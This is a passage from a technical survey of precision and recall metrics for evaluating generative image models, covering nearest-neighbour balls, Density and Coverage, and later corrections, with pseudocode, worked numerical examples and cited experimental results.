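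A weak classifier makes the model look better than it is, but a strong one can also mislead. Sajjadi and colleagues objected in 2018 that a classifier might separate the sets using one barely visible artifact and so rank a better model below a worse one. That result would be correct by the definition but of little use to someone who wants to know whether the pictures look right. Simon and colleagues therefore used VGG-Face, a face-recognition network, as the embedding when they compared face generators, so that odd backgrounds would count for less. That comparison had only 100 test images on each side, which gives an error rate near one half a standard error of 0.05. Picking the best cut-off on the same images also lowers the estimate slightly.

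The method is still in use. *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* (2025) proposes training the same generator several times from different random starting weights, estimating a curve for each, and measuring how much the precision varies at each level of recall. A difference between two models smaller than this spread may be due to chance in training.

### Votes among neighbours

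Sykes and colleagues keep the classifier but drop the training. To classify an item z, they find its k nearest neighbours among the pooled real and generated samples and count how many are real and how many are generated. They label z as real if

$$\gamma \cdot (\text{real neighbours}) \ge (\text{generated neighbours}).$$

With γ = 1 this is a majority vote. An item with 30 real and 70 generated neighbours is classified as generated at γ = 1 and as real once γ reaches 7/3. For each λ, the method keeps the smallest λ·FPR + FNR over all values of γ. In the limit of many samples, γ = λ is an optimal choice, but with finite samples another value can be better.

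One neighbour search is enough for the whole curve, because the vote depends only on the number of real neighbours, which is between 0 and k. With k = 100, there are at most 102 rules. With k = 4, there are six, and two of those label every item the same way. Most of the computation is in the distances. With 10,000 samples from each distribution, half of them for voting and half for testing, a direct search computes 100 million distances.

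The kernel version counts the real and generated samples within a fixed radius of z instead of the k nearest. The radius, or bandwidth, is hard to choose, especially in many dimensions. Two random points from a standard Gaussian in 64 dimensions are typically about 11 apart. A radius of 8 around one of them contains fewer than one in a thousand of the others, and a radius of 14 contains more than 99%. If the radius is too small, it contains no samples to vote, and if it is too large, it contains nearly all of them, so every item gets the same vote.

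**Data splitting** means using separate samples for voting and for scoring the rule. Without it, every test item, real or generated, is its own nearest neighbour and votes for its own class, so the classifier looks better than it is and the estimated curve is too low. Splitting removes this bias, but the classifier is still imperfect, so on average the estimated curve tends to be too high. Sykes and colleagues suspect that earlier estimators gave encouraging results partly because these two errors cancelled. They prove that, with splitting, the average estimate approaches the true curve as the number of samples n grows, provided that k also grows but more slowly, so they use k = √n.

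They tested this on pairs of 64-dimensional Gaussians, whose true curve they could compute from the likelihood ratio. They drew 10,000 samples from each Gaussian and scored each estimate by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true curve, which is the area under both curves divided by the area under at least one of them. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match. They also turned two existing pairs of scores into curves, the nearest-neighbour balls of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues and the Coverage score of Naeem and colleagues. Each cell below gives the IoU for shifts of one and three standard deviations, in that order.

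| Setting | Vote | Kernel | Balls | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4, split | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.72 / 0.24 | 0.69 / 0.13 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
| k = 4, no split | 0.70 / 0.61 | 0.62 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.63 |
| k = 100, split | 0.87 / 0.84 | 0.84 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.63 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| k = 100, no split | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.94 / 0.90 | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.96 |

The choice of k matters more than the choice of method. A classifier with four voters is noisy, and without splitting, one of the four is the item itself. With 100 voters, both problems shrink. The best row is the one without splitting, although the proof covers only the version with splitting. Sykes and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows marginal, which is fair for Coverage but less so for the balls, where the difference reaches 0.20.

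They also tested a mixture of four Gaussians in which the model dropped one mode, invented another and gave the other two the wrong proportions. With splitting and k = √n, the vote and Coverage curves nearly coincided and lay very close to the true curve. The ball curve was too high and failed to show the wrong proportions. The kernel curve was poor near its ends because a fixed radius discriminates badly in the sparse tails of a Gaussian.

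These results did not carry over to more realistic data. Sykes and colleagues embedded 50,000 real faces and 50,000 StyleGAN faces at each of several truncation settings, using DINOv2, a general-purpose image network. They fitted a Gaussian to each set and drew new samples from the Gaussians, so they again knew the true curve. They repeated this with more and more of the embedding's dimensions. When they compared real with generated faces, the IoU of the vote method with splitting fell from about 0.9 in 2 dimensions to about 0.3 in 50. The balls did best because they underestimate the curve, and the true curve was itself close to the origin, since Gaussians in many dimensions hardly overlap. When they compared each Gaussian with itself, where the true precision and recall are both 1, the balls quickly became the worst method as dimensions were added.

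In a test without fitted Gaussians, they generated two sets of 40,000 landscapes with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, using the same prompt and settings for both, so the true precision and recall are 1. The balls gave a highest precision of 0.73 and a highest recall of 0.74. Coverage gave 0.97 for both, and the vote with splitting gave exactly 1. The vote's result is weak evidence of its accuracy, because it can give precision 1 for any model. The highest precision comes from a rule that never mislabels a real test image. If even one real test image has no real neighbours among its voters, the only such rule labels everything as real, which gives precision 1. Sykes and colleagues themselves found that the vote tends to overestimate the ends of the curve.

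The estimators can even differ on whether precision or recall is lower. With "butterfly" as the prompt for the reference images and "blue butterfly" for the model's, the balls gave a highest precision of 0.65 and a highest recall of 0.21, while Coverage gave 0.14 and 0.42. The narrower prompt should mainly lower recall, but the blue butterflies also had more varied backgrounds than those in the reference set, which may explain some loss of precision. The true curve is unknown, and Sykes and colleagues conclude that no method is best overall.

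### Seeing where the loss lies

A curve gives the size of the loss but does not identify the images responsible. Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, attach a number to each item instead. With p and q for the densities of P and Q, the relative density ratio is

$$r(x) = \frac{2\,p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}.$$

The ratio r(x) is 1 where the model produces an item exactly as often as the reference does, near 0 where the model produces items that are rare or absent in the reference, and near 2 where the model misses reference data. In the example with P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0) and Q = (0.7, 0.1, 0, 0.2), it is 0.83 for 1s, 1.5 for 2s, 2 for 3s and 0 for scribbles. The best judge at λ labels an item real when λp(x) ≥ q(x), which is equivalent to r(x) ≥ 2/(1 + λ), so the ratio contains all the information needed to draw the curve.

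The plain ratio p/q holds the same information, but it goes to infinity wherever the model produces nothing, so the bounded version is easier for a neural network to learn. Xu and colleagues train the network on real and generated samples with a loss that also yields an overall distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.293 for distributions with no overlap. On MNIST, this distance was 0.277 for a VAE and 0.135 for a GAN. The GAN's ratios spanned the full range, so it had good coverage, but it produced too few 1s and 6s and too many rounded shapes such as 5s and 8s.

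Xu and colleagues got a more extreme result for faces when they compared 160,000 generated by DDIM, a diffusion model, with the real photographs in the CelebA collection. The lowest ratio among the real photographs was 0.10, and 159,719 of the generated faces were below it, although they looked realistic. The faces with the lowest ratios were mostly frontal portraits with even lighting and plain backgrounds. In a regression on CelebA's 40 labelled attributes, photographs labelled "5 o'clock shadow" were the most under-represented. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a difficulty with cast shadows, but in CelebA the label refers to stubble.

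Two features of this experiment probably exaggerate the gap. The researchers evaluated the network on the same faces it was trained on, which data splitting is meant to prevent. They also worked on raw pixels, where a network can use details that no viewer would notice. They had tried using a feature space, but found that it smoothed out the differences and that the results depended heavily on the choice of features.

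The method is perhaps most useful for data that people cannot judge by eye. Xu and colleagues applied it to gut bacteria from the American Gut Project, with 614 species per sample, and evaluated the ratio on held-out samples. The generated samples looked fine on biologists' usual diversity plots, but the ratio showed that most of them lay outside the region of the real data and that the model under-represented large groups of bacteria such as Clostridia.

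## Estimating the support with nearest-neighbour balls

Image papers that report "precision" and "recall" without further explanation nearly always use the estimator that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues published in 2019. It estimates only the two support scores, not the whole curve, and approximates each support with a union of balls. A generated image counts as plausible if it is close enough to some real image, and the distance allowed depends on how tightly the real images are packed in that neighbourhood.

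### The algorithm

Both scores come from one function, called twice:

```
share_inside(A, B, k):
    for each point a in A:
        d = distances from a to every point in A
        r[a] = the (k+1)-th smallest value in d
    n = 0
    for each point b in B:
        if distance(a, b) <= r[a] for any a in A:
            n = n + 1
    return n / (number of points in B)

precision = share_inside(real, generated, k)
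recall    = share_inside(generated, real, k)
```

The inputs are feature vectors, so the images have already been embedded. The first loop computes a radius for each point in A, which is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour within A. The code takes the (k+1)-th smallest distance because the list includes the point's distance to itself, which is 0. The radii don't depend on B, so the radii around real images are the same for every model under test.

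The second loop is the membership test. A point in B counts if it lies inside at least one ball, and it counts once, whether one ball contains it or fifty. The last line takes the average. With x for the real points, y for the generated ones and r for the radii, the two averages are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert y_j - x_i\rVert \le r_k(x_i)\text{ for some } i\big], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\lVert x_i - y_j\rVert \le r_k(y_j)\text{ for some } j\big].$$

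Almost all the computation goes into pairwise distances. With 50,000 samples per set, there are 2.5 billion pairs each for real-to-real, generated-to-generated and real-to-generated distances. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues needed about eight minutes for this on one GPU of the time, compared with four minutes for FID and fourteen for generating the images.

### The defaults and the effect of k

The defaults are k = 3 and 50,000 samples from each distribution, with the sample size following common practice with FID. As features, the researchers used the activations after the second fully connected layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. They also tried activations from its earlier, convolutional layers, which preserve more of an image's layout, but these worked considerably worse, presumably because even a large sample rarely contains two images with nearly the same layout.

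The setting k controls the size of the balls. On average, a ball around a real image holds a fraction k/N of the probability of P, which is 0.006% at the defaults. If k is too small, there are gaps between the balls, and good images that fall into them count as implausible. If k is too large, the balls extend beyond the support, and bad images count as plausible. Raising k never shrinks a ball, so neither precision nor recall can fall.

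Kynkäänniemi and colleagues plotted both scores for k = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, using one StyleGAN at many levels of truncation. The scores rose and fell with k fairly consistently until they reached 1 or 0 and stayed there, at which point they can't be used to tell models apart. They chose k = 3 because it avoided this most of the time on the datasets and GANs they tried. A reviewer had asked how to adjust k when the number of samples or the training data changes, but the published version gives only recommended values and no rule for adjusting them.

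### An example with five points per set

Suppose the features are single numbers, so each ball is an interval. The real points are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the generated points are 0.5, 1.5, 9, 12 and 15.

| Point | Radius, k = 1 | Ball, k = 1 | Radius, k = 2 | Ball, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| real 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 2 | −2 to 2 |
| real 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| real 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
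| real 3 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| real 10 | 7 | 3 to 17 | 8 | 2 to 18 |
| generated 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | 8.5 | −8 to 9 |
| generated 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 7.5 | −6 to 9 |
| generated 9 | 3 | 6 to 12 | 6 | 3 to 15 |
| generated 12 | 3 | 9 to 15 | 3 | 9 to 15 |
| generated 15 | 3 | 12 to 18 | 6 | 9 to 21 |

With k = 1, every generated point lies in some real ball, so precision is 1.0. Four of the five real points lie in a generated ball, so recall is 0.8. The exception is 3, which falls in the gap between 2.5 and 6. With k = 2, the generated balls grow enough to close the gap, and both scores are 1.0.

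A perfect precision is hard to defend here. The only real point near the generated points 9, 12 and 15 is the outlier at 10, and its ball is very large because it has no close neighbours. If the outlier were at 4 instead, precision would be 0.4 for both values of k, so this one point accounts for 0.6 of the score.

Recall has the same weakness, and here the model itself can cause it. If the real points stay the same and the generated points are −30, −5, 20, 45 and 70, with k = 1, each generated point has a radius of 25. The ball around −5 runs from −30 to 20 and covers all the real data, so recall is 1.0. The balls around the real points together run from −1 to 17 and contain no generated point, so precision is 0. No pair of distributions can have these as its true scores, because every point on the true curve satisfies α = λβ, so if precision is 0 everywhere, recall is too.

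*VideoMDM* (2026), a study of generated 3D human motion, criticizes recall on these grounds for rewarding exaggerated diversity. Its variant instead draws a ball around each real point, with a radius set by the other real points, and counts how many balls contain a generated point. In the example with widely spaced points, this variant gives a recall of 0. It uses the same formula as the 2020 Coverage score, discussed in the next section.

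Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw a milder case when they replaced a random subset of StyleGAN's internal input vectors with the average vector. This makes the output less varied, yet recall rose slightly. They attributed the rise to how the balls change as samples become sparser.

### Four versions of StyleGAN

The main evidence for the estimator in 2019 was a comparison of four StyleGAN set-ups that differed in truncation and training time. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues judged by eye which scores matched the images.

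| Set-up | What the faces look like | Balls: precision | Balls: recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, heavily truncated | very good, very alike | high | low | 91.7 |
| B | good, more varied | somewhat lower | higher | 16.9 |
| C, tuned for the best FID | more varied still, some distorted | lower again | higher again | 4.5 |
| D | as varied, nearly all broken | much lower | about as in C | 16.7 |

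FID ranked C clearly first and A far behind the others, and did not distinguish B from D. The clustering method, with 20 clusters and the F-scores, rated B, C and D as essentially perfect and gave A the lowest precision. Only the nearest-neighbour balls showed precision falling from A to D and recall rising from A to C.

The clustering method's result for D is plainly wrong, which fits the later finding that coarse clusters push the curve up. Its result for A is harder to judge. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues attributed it to the dense packing of truncated images, which could leave some clusters with no real images. Using fewer clusters reduces that error but inflates recall. The nearest-neighbour method avoids the problem because it never pools the real and generated images.

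But part of the disagreement about A is over definitions. Suppose the truncated faces are flawless and match the reference exactly within a region that holds 1% of its mass. The true curve is then a rectangle with its corner at precision 1 and recall 0.01, and the true F₁/₈ is 0.40. Even a perfect clustering method would give A a low precision score, because F₁/₈ penalizes a model that covers very little. A's support score is 1.

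The same paper used the balls to examine differences that FID had hidden. BigGAN's pictures of lemons and broccoli had better FIDs (46.4 and 40.2) than those of trumpets and park benches (100.4 and 80.3), but their recall was worse, and very low. Lemons look much alike, so a model that misses most of the variation among them still comes close to their mean and covariance. These scores came from about 1,300 real images per class, so each ball held a far larger share of its distribution than in the runs with 50,000.

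The researchers also measured precision and recall for copies of StyleGAN saved during a single training run. The copies covered a range of trade-offs between the two scores, so the researchers kept every copy that no other copy beat on both, instead of picking the one with the lowest FID. When they removed a layer meant to encourage variety, precision rose, recall fell and the best FID worsened from 4.43 to 8.58. Removing a normalization step raised recall and gave an FID of 4.16, a record for that dataset. Across these variants, FID tended to be better when recall was high than when precision was high.

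### Scoring a single image

Precision gives each generated image only a yes or a no. To rank images, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues turned the membership test into a ratio, which they call the realism score:

$$R(y) = \max_i \frac{r_k(x_i)}{\lVert y - x_i\rVert}.$$

The realism score R of a generated image y is the largest value, over all real images, of the ball's radius divided by the distance from the ball's centre to y. R is at least 1 exactly when y is inside some ball.

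Applied as written, the formula can wrongly rank a generated image near an outlier above one in the middle of the data. In the five-point example with k = 1, the generated point 9 is at distance 1 from the outlier, whose radius is 7, so R = 7. The point 0.5 lies between two ordinary real points and gets R = 2.

The remedy is to leave out the half of the balls with the largest radii. In the example, the four small balls tie at the median radius of 1, so only the ball around 10 is left out. The score of 9 drops to 1/6, while the score of 0.5 stays at 2. The remaining balls underestimate the support, so a generated image can count towards precision and still have R below 1.

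Kynkäänniemi and colleagues kept all the balls when computing precision. They argued that the oversized balls are rare and far apart, so only a small share of a large set of generated images will land in them, although a single image that does can get a very inaccurate score. The argument depends on where the model puts its samples, and it fails in the five-point example, where three of the five generated points are close to the outlier.

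In a test on eight ImageNet classes, the BigGAN images with the highest realism scores showed a clear object of the right kind, while the object in the lowest-scoring images was often distorted beyond recognition. Low-scoring StyleGAN faces often had hats, microphones or unusual backgrounds, which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues thought the generator could not produce well. The highest-scoring faces had less of that variety, so a high score partly reflects how ordinary a picture is.

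Another experiment used the score to map the generator's inputs. The researchers took 500,000 pairs of inputs whose images all had R of at least 1 and generated images along a gradual path from one input to the other. Only 2.4% of the paths had R below 0.9 for more than a quarter of their images.

Some later per-image scores are also called "realism" but use a different formula. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) defines "realism" as the distance from a synthetic image to its third-nearest real training image, so lower is better. It defines "diversity" as the distance to the third-nearest other synthetic image. The realism distance isn't divided by a local radius, so a good image of a rare lesion can score badly simply because the real examples of that lesion are far apart.

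### How papers use the estimator now

Image generation papers usually treat precision and recall as secondary to FID. *Back to Basics* (2025), which introduced the JiT models, reports them in an appendix "for completeness", as does *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026). In the second paper, eight ImageNet generators have precisions between 0.76 and 0.82 and recalls between 0.60 and 0.67. Doubling the training time of one of them raised its recall from 0.617 to 0.624. The paper's precision and recall for JiT-H, 0.78 and 0.62, come from *Back to Basics*.

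Vashist and Li (2026), in *ROMS-IMLE*, present a generator that makes an image in one step. On CIFAR-10 its FID is 3.93, worse than the best rival's 2.87, but its precision is 0.91 and its recall 0.80, while no rival in the table exceeds 0.70 precision or 0.60 recall. Vashist and Li take the high precision and recall as evidence that the samples are realistic and varied. Their training method may also suit the metric unusually well, since it repeatedly matches each real image to its nearest generated image and pulls the two together. On ImageNet, where the model works on compressed images, the advantage disappears. Its precision is 0.79 and its recall 0.50, against 0.78 and 0.63 for a one-step rival with a better FID.

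Studies of models trained on their own output use precision and recall to separate loss of quality from loss of variety. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023) repeatedly retrained a diffusion model on mixtures of real and generated images. Precision fell with each round, while recall rose. Scattered samples enlarging the generated balls could explain why recall rose as the images deteriorated, but the study did not test this.

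In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) used the same metrics to test ways of choosing which generated images to train on when the reference data are skewed towards a few classes. On the STL-10 image collection, a method that matches the covariance of the reference features had a worse FID than random choice (131 against 95) but better precision (0.59 against 0.49) and recall (0.55 against 0.53). Skewed selection probably distorts the class proportions, which affects FID but hardly changes a support score.

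Three other papers add to the range of settings behind these numbers. *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* (2026) evaluates generated MNIST digits, *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) evaluates pictures of birds, and *CLUE* (2025) evaluates a text-to-image method meant to produce more varied images.

| Work | Features | k | A point counts if |
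|---|---|---|---|
| Kynkäänniemi and colleagues | VGG-16 | 3 | any ball contains it |
| Bertrand and colleagues | Inception-v3 | 4 | any ball contains it |
| Vashist and Li | Inception-v3 | 3 | any ball contains it |
| *Coreset-Induced Conditional Velocity Flow Matching* | Inception-v3 | 5 | any ball contains it |
| *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* | DINOv2 | 5 | its nearest neighbour's ball contains it |
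| *CLUE* (recall only) | Inception-v3, fine-tuned | 10 | the nearest generated image is within a set distance |

Most of these papers replace VGG-16 with Inception-v3, the network used for FID. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had found that this gave very similar results. Even so, Vashist and Li warn that differences in protocol between papers, especially in the version of the Inception weights, can shift the scores. They computed the scores that competing papers had not published, using the same protocol for each.

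The changed test in the bird study is stricter than the original because it checks only the ball around the nearest real point. In the five-point example with k = 1, a generated point at 5 lies in the large ball around 10, so the original test accepts it. But its nearest real neighbour is 3, whose ball ends at 4, so the changed test rejects it. The test in *CLUE* drops the local radius, so the same distance counts as close in crowded and in empty regions.

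The digit study found that the scores rise with k, as the definition guarantees. It also computed both scores against training images and against unseen test images. The results differed by at most 0.008, which the study cited as a sign that the model had not memorized its training data. But a model that had memorized it could pass the same check, since copies of training digits also fall near most test digits.

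The number of samples has also changed, often without comment. Many ImageNet papers, including *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025), evaluate 50,000 generated images with the code that Dhariwal and Nichol released in 2021 with their diffusion model ADM. *Velocity Scaling in Flow Matching* (2026) notes that this code computes precision and recall from stored features of only 10,000 real images, while FID uses a separate set of reference statistics. The original method used equal numbers of real and generated images. With 10,000 real images and k = 3, the ball around each real image holds on average 0.03% of the reference distribution, five times as much as in 2019.

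## Other ways of counting points in neighbourhoods

In the method of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, an outlier gets a very large ball, and every item that falls into it counts in full. Most later estimators are meant to fix this fault.

Naeem and colleagues showed that a single outlier among the real samples can make precision rise when it should fall. They gradually moved a 64-dimensional generated Gaussian away from an identical real one. After they added one outlier to the real samples, precision began to rise again once the shift exceeded 0.5 in every coordinate.

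Outliers affect recall more than precision in practice, because recall uses balls around generated samples and models often generate outliers. Naeem and colleagues took StyleGAN's images of faces and bedrooms, removed the most isolated ones (one for every ten others) and then gradually put them back. These images were more distorted than the rest, yet adding them raised recall by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms.

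### Each score as a classifier's error

Sykes and colleagues found a common form for most of these estimators. The highest precision on the curve is the limit of the smallest λ·FPR + FNR as λ grows. Because λ weights the error of labelling real images as generated, this limit equals the lowest false negative rate among classifiers that never make that error. Each estimator replaces the search over all classifiers with one fixed rule, and its score is the share of generated samples that the rule labels as real.

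For the ball method, the rule labels an item as real if it lies inside the ball of at least one real sample. The rule makes no errors on the real samples only because each lies in its own ball, so its accuracy on them doesn't show how well it would label new real images. The outlier fault occurs when a single sample makes the rule label a large, mostly empty region as real.

Recall works the same way with P and Q swapped. Most of the estimators below change the rule, but symmetric precision and recall, from 2023, use two existing rules and report the lower result.

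### Density and Coverage

Naeem and colleagues draw balls only around the real samples, with the same radii r as before, and count differently:

$$\text{Density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\lVert y_j - x_i\rVert \le r_k(x_i)\big],$$

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\lVert y_j - x_i\rVert \le r_k(x_i)\text{ for some } j\big].$$

Density replaces precision. It counts how many balls around real samples contain each generated sample and divides by k, whereas precision depends only on whether at least one ball does. Coverage replaces recall and is the share of balls around real samples that contain at least one generated sample. Because both metrics use only balls around real samples, a stray generated sample can't enlarge any ball, and the radii need computing only once per dataset instead of once per model.

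In the five-point example with k = 2, the generated point 0.5 lies in two real balls, 1.5 lies in four, and 9, 12 and 15 lie only in the outlier's ball. These nine hits give a Density of 9/(2 × 5) = 0.9. Coverage is 1.0 because every real ball contains a generated point. The outlier accounts for a third of Density, compared with three-fifths of precision, so Density only partly corrects for the outlier, and the correction depends on k. With k = 1 there are seven hits and Density is 1.4, while precision is 1.0 for both values of k.

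Density averages 1 for a perfect model, but it can exceed 1. A new draw from P falls in any particular real ball with probability k/N, so on average it lies in k of the N balls and contributes 1 to the score. Some places lie in many more balls than others. The point 1.5 is among the crowded real points and contributes 2, and a model that puts all its samples in such places scores above 1.

This effect can be very large in high-dimensional feature spaces, because points near the middle of the data can lie in many balls. Park and Kim point out in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023) that with 50,000 real samples and k = 5, one generated sample can contribute up to 10,000. When they varied the spread of a generated Gaussian around the centre of the real one, Density reached nearly 1,000.

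Density can also hide bad samples, because each point's contribution is uncapped and high contributions can offset zeros. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) gives an example with three generated points and k = 2. Two of the points each lie in three balls and contribute 1.5, while the third lies in none and contributes 0, so Density is exactly 1.

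Outliers among the real samples also remain a problem, because their balls are so large that they often overlap. Park and Kim note that a generated sample inside the balls of s outliers contributes s/k, which is 1 for five outliers at k = 5. Salvy and colleagues found this problem in RESFLOW, a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10. Its Density was 2.47, although 48,373 of the 50,000 real balls contained none of its images. Four balls contained more than 10,000 each. The centres of these four balls were a ship in a nearly uniform grey picture, a cat on an object of its own colour, a horse that seemed to have two legs, and a toy ship on a stand.

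This probably explains a result in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (Fox, Swarup and Adiga, 2025). The study compared fidelity scores with how often people mistook each model's images for photographs. Density agreed with these human judgements on ImageNet but correlated strongly and negatively with them on CIFAR-10, where some of the weakest models got the highest Density.

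Fox and colleagues also worked out what Density estimates when samples are plentiful. Exchanging the two sums turns it into an average over real samples, in which each term compares the number of generated and real samples in a ball. That ratio estimates q(x)/p(x), so the average approaches

$$\int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx = 1.$$

The integral is 1 for every model that stays inside the support of P. For other models, it equals Q(supp P), the support precision. Density therefore saturates like the score it replaced, provided that k grows with the sample. Fox and colleagues still consider density informative for comparing models at the same sample size, because it approaches 1 at different speeds for different models.

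Sykes and colleagues show that Coverage counts a real sample as covered exactly when at least one of its k nearest neighbours in the pooled data is generated. For a perfect model and k = 5, each neighbour is equally likely to be real or generated, so all five are real about 3% of the time and Coverage averages about 0.97. If half of the model's samples are perfect and the other half are noise far from the data, each neighbour is generated with probability 1/3. All five are then real about 13% of the time, and Coverage is still about 0.87.

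Coverage changes so little because a single generated sample is enough to cover a ball, and it can cover many balls at once. In the five-point example, the points 1.5 and 9 alone would give a Coverage of 1.0. Park and Kim regard this as a conceptual flaw, since a few centrally placed generated samples can lie in the balls of many widely scattered real samples.

### Several points per ball

Cheema and Urner require more than one point in *Precision Recall Cover* (2023). Their definition starts from distributions. For a generated item y, let B_Q(y, b) be the smallest ball around y that holds a share b of Q. Then

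$$\text{precision cover} = \Pr_{y\sim Q}\big[P(B_Q(y,b)) \ge a\big],$$

where a is at most b, and recall cover swaps P and Q. Both thresholds are the user's choice. They express how common a region has to be before it matters, and how much of the other distribution it needs to hold.

When precision cover is estimated from samples, the ball around each generated point extends to its K-th nearest generated neighbour, and the point counts if the ball contains at least m real points. Recall cover swaps the roles of real and generated points, so it equals Coverage when m = 1. With K = m = 2, precision cover and recall cover are both 0.6 in the five-point example. The generated points 12 and 15 don't count towards precision cover because the outlier is the only real point in their balls.

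Requiring several points also makes recall depend on how often the model produces each kind of item. Salvy and colleagues use the recommended setting of three points in a ball that reaches the ninth neighbour. With equal sample sizes, a region counts as covered if the model produces points there at least about a third as often as they occur in the data. The model that draws a 9 once in ten thousand images has a support recall of 1 but a recall cover of about 0.9.

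The same threshold can lower precision when a model's samples are close together. The ball around each sample is then small and may contain too few real points, even if the samples are realistic. Salvy and colleagues replaced nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with more photographs from the remaining class, and precision cover fell even though every image was real.

Cheema and Urner prove that with small enough thresholds the population scores come arbitrarily close to the support scores, and that for identical distributions the sample version reaches 1 with high probability once samples are plentiful. These guarantees do not cover the usual settings. One of them says that the estimator will recognize all adequately covered regions with probability 1 − 2δ, but in d dimensions it requires

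$$m > 9\left((d+1)\ln(2M) + \ln\frac{8}{\delta}\right).$$

For 10,000 generated samples in 64 dimensions and a probability of 90%, m would have to exceed 5,800. At the recommended ratio of one to three, each ball would then need more than 17,400 samples, which exceeds the 10,000 available.

### A fixed radius

Park and Kim use the same radius around every real sample and let the score decline with distance. The radius is

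$$R = \frac{a}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_k(x_i),$$

with k = 4 and a = 1.2. A generated item y belongs to the neighbourhood of a real sample x with probability 1 − ‖y − x‖/R, or 0 beyond R. Treating the neighbourhoods as independent, they obtain the probability that y belongs to at least one:

$$s(y) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lVert y - x_i\rVert}{R}\right)\right).$$

Probabilistic precision is the average of s over the generated samples, and probabilistic recall is the same average with the real and generated sets swapped. Viewed as a classifier, the method labels an item as real with some probability instead of by a yes-or-no rule.

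An outlier's long radius now only raises the average over all the samples, which has little effect when there are thousands. Even in the five-point example, with k = 2, R is only 3.36. The generated points 9, 12 and 15 score 0.70, 0.40 and 0, and probabilistic precision is 0.62. Recall is still 0.98, because the generated points lie far apart, which makes their common radius large.

The drawback is that the radius no longer adapts to the density of the data. If the real examples of a rare kind of image are more than R apart, a flawless new example will probably also be more than R from all of them and score 0, which local radii were meant to prevent.

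### Leaving out sparse regions

Another approach is to exclude outliers from the support before counting anything. *TopP&R* (2023), short for topological precision and recall, smooths each sample set with a kernel and keeps only the regions where the resulting density estimate is reliable. With Ŝ_P and Ŝ_Q for the two estimated supports,

$$\text{TopP} = \frac{\#\{j : y_j \in \hat S_P \cap \hat S_Q\}}{\#\{j : y_j \in \hat S_Q\}},$$

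and TopR is the same ratio for the real samples with P and Q swapped.

An isolated real image no longer extends the support. However, generated samples outside Ŝ_Q are left out of both the numerator and the denominator, so a model's errors do not lower its precision if they are scattered thinly enough. The user also has to choose the kernel widths, for which *TopP&R* offers guidelines. The method has a proof of consistency, but Sykes and colleagues object that the proof assumes distributions without tails and covers only the ends of the precision-recall curve.

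Alpha-precision, from *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, also leaves out the sparsest real data. To estimate it, one trains a network to map the real data into a small ball around a fixed centre. The region that holds a fraction alpha of the data is then a ball around the same centre, whose radius is the alpha-quantile of the real data's distances to the centre. Alpha-precision is the share of generated samples inside this region. In classifier terms, the rule has a false positive rate of 1 − alpha instead of 0.

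We can see the effect in the five-point example by skipping the network and measuring distances from the mean of the real points, 3.2. At alpha = 1 the ball reaches the outlier and precision is 0.6. At alpha = 0.8 the ball excludes the outlier and precision drops to 0.4.

Beta-recall begins with a ball around the mean of the generated samples that holds a fraction beta of them, and counts the real samples that have one of these generated samples close by. Räisä and colleagues reviewed the integrated versions, which combine all the thresholds. For precision this is

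$$1 - 2\int_0^1 \lvert P_\alpha - \alpha\rvert\, d\alpha,$$

where P_α is the alpha-precision at threshold α. A perfect model has P_α = α at every threshold and scores 1. A model that misses the data completely scores 0, but so does one that always produces the single most typical item, because its P_α is 1 throughout. The integrated score therefore measures whether the output is as spread out as the data, as well as whether it is plausible. It also depends on a single ball describing the data well, which is a lot to ask of the network when the data have many separate modes.

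### Clipped Density and Clipped Coverage

Salvy and colleagues keep the balls of Density and Coverage but put limits on them. For Clipped Density, they cap every radius at the median radius and every generated sample's contribution at 1:

$$R_i = \min\big(r_k(x_i),\ \operatorname{median}_l\, r_k(x_l)\big),$$

$$D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\min\left(1,\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\lVert y_j - x_i\rVert \le R_i\big]\right).$$

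The first cap limits how much a real outlier can add to the score, and the second prevents a generated sample in a crowded region from making up for a bad one. In the example where Density was 1, the two central points now contribute 1 each and the score is 2/3.

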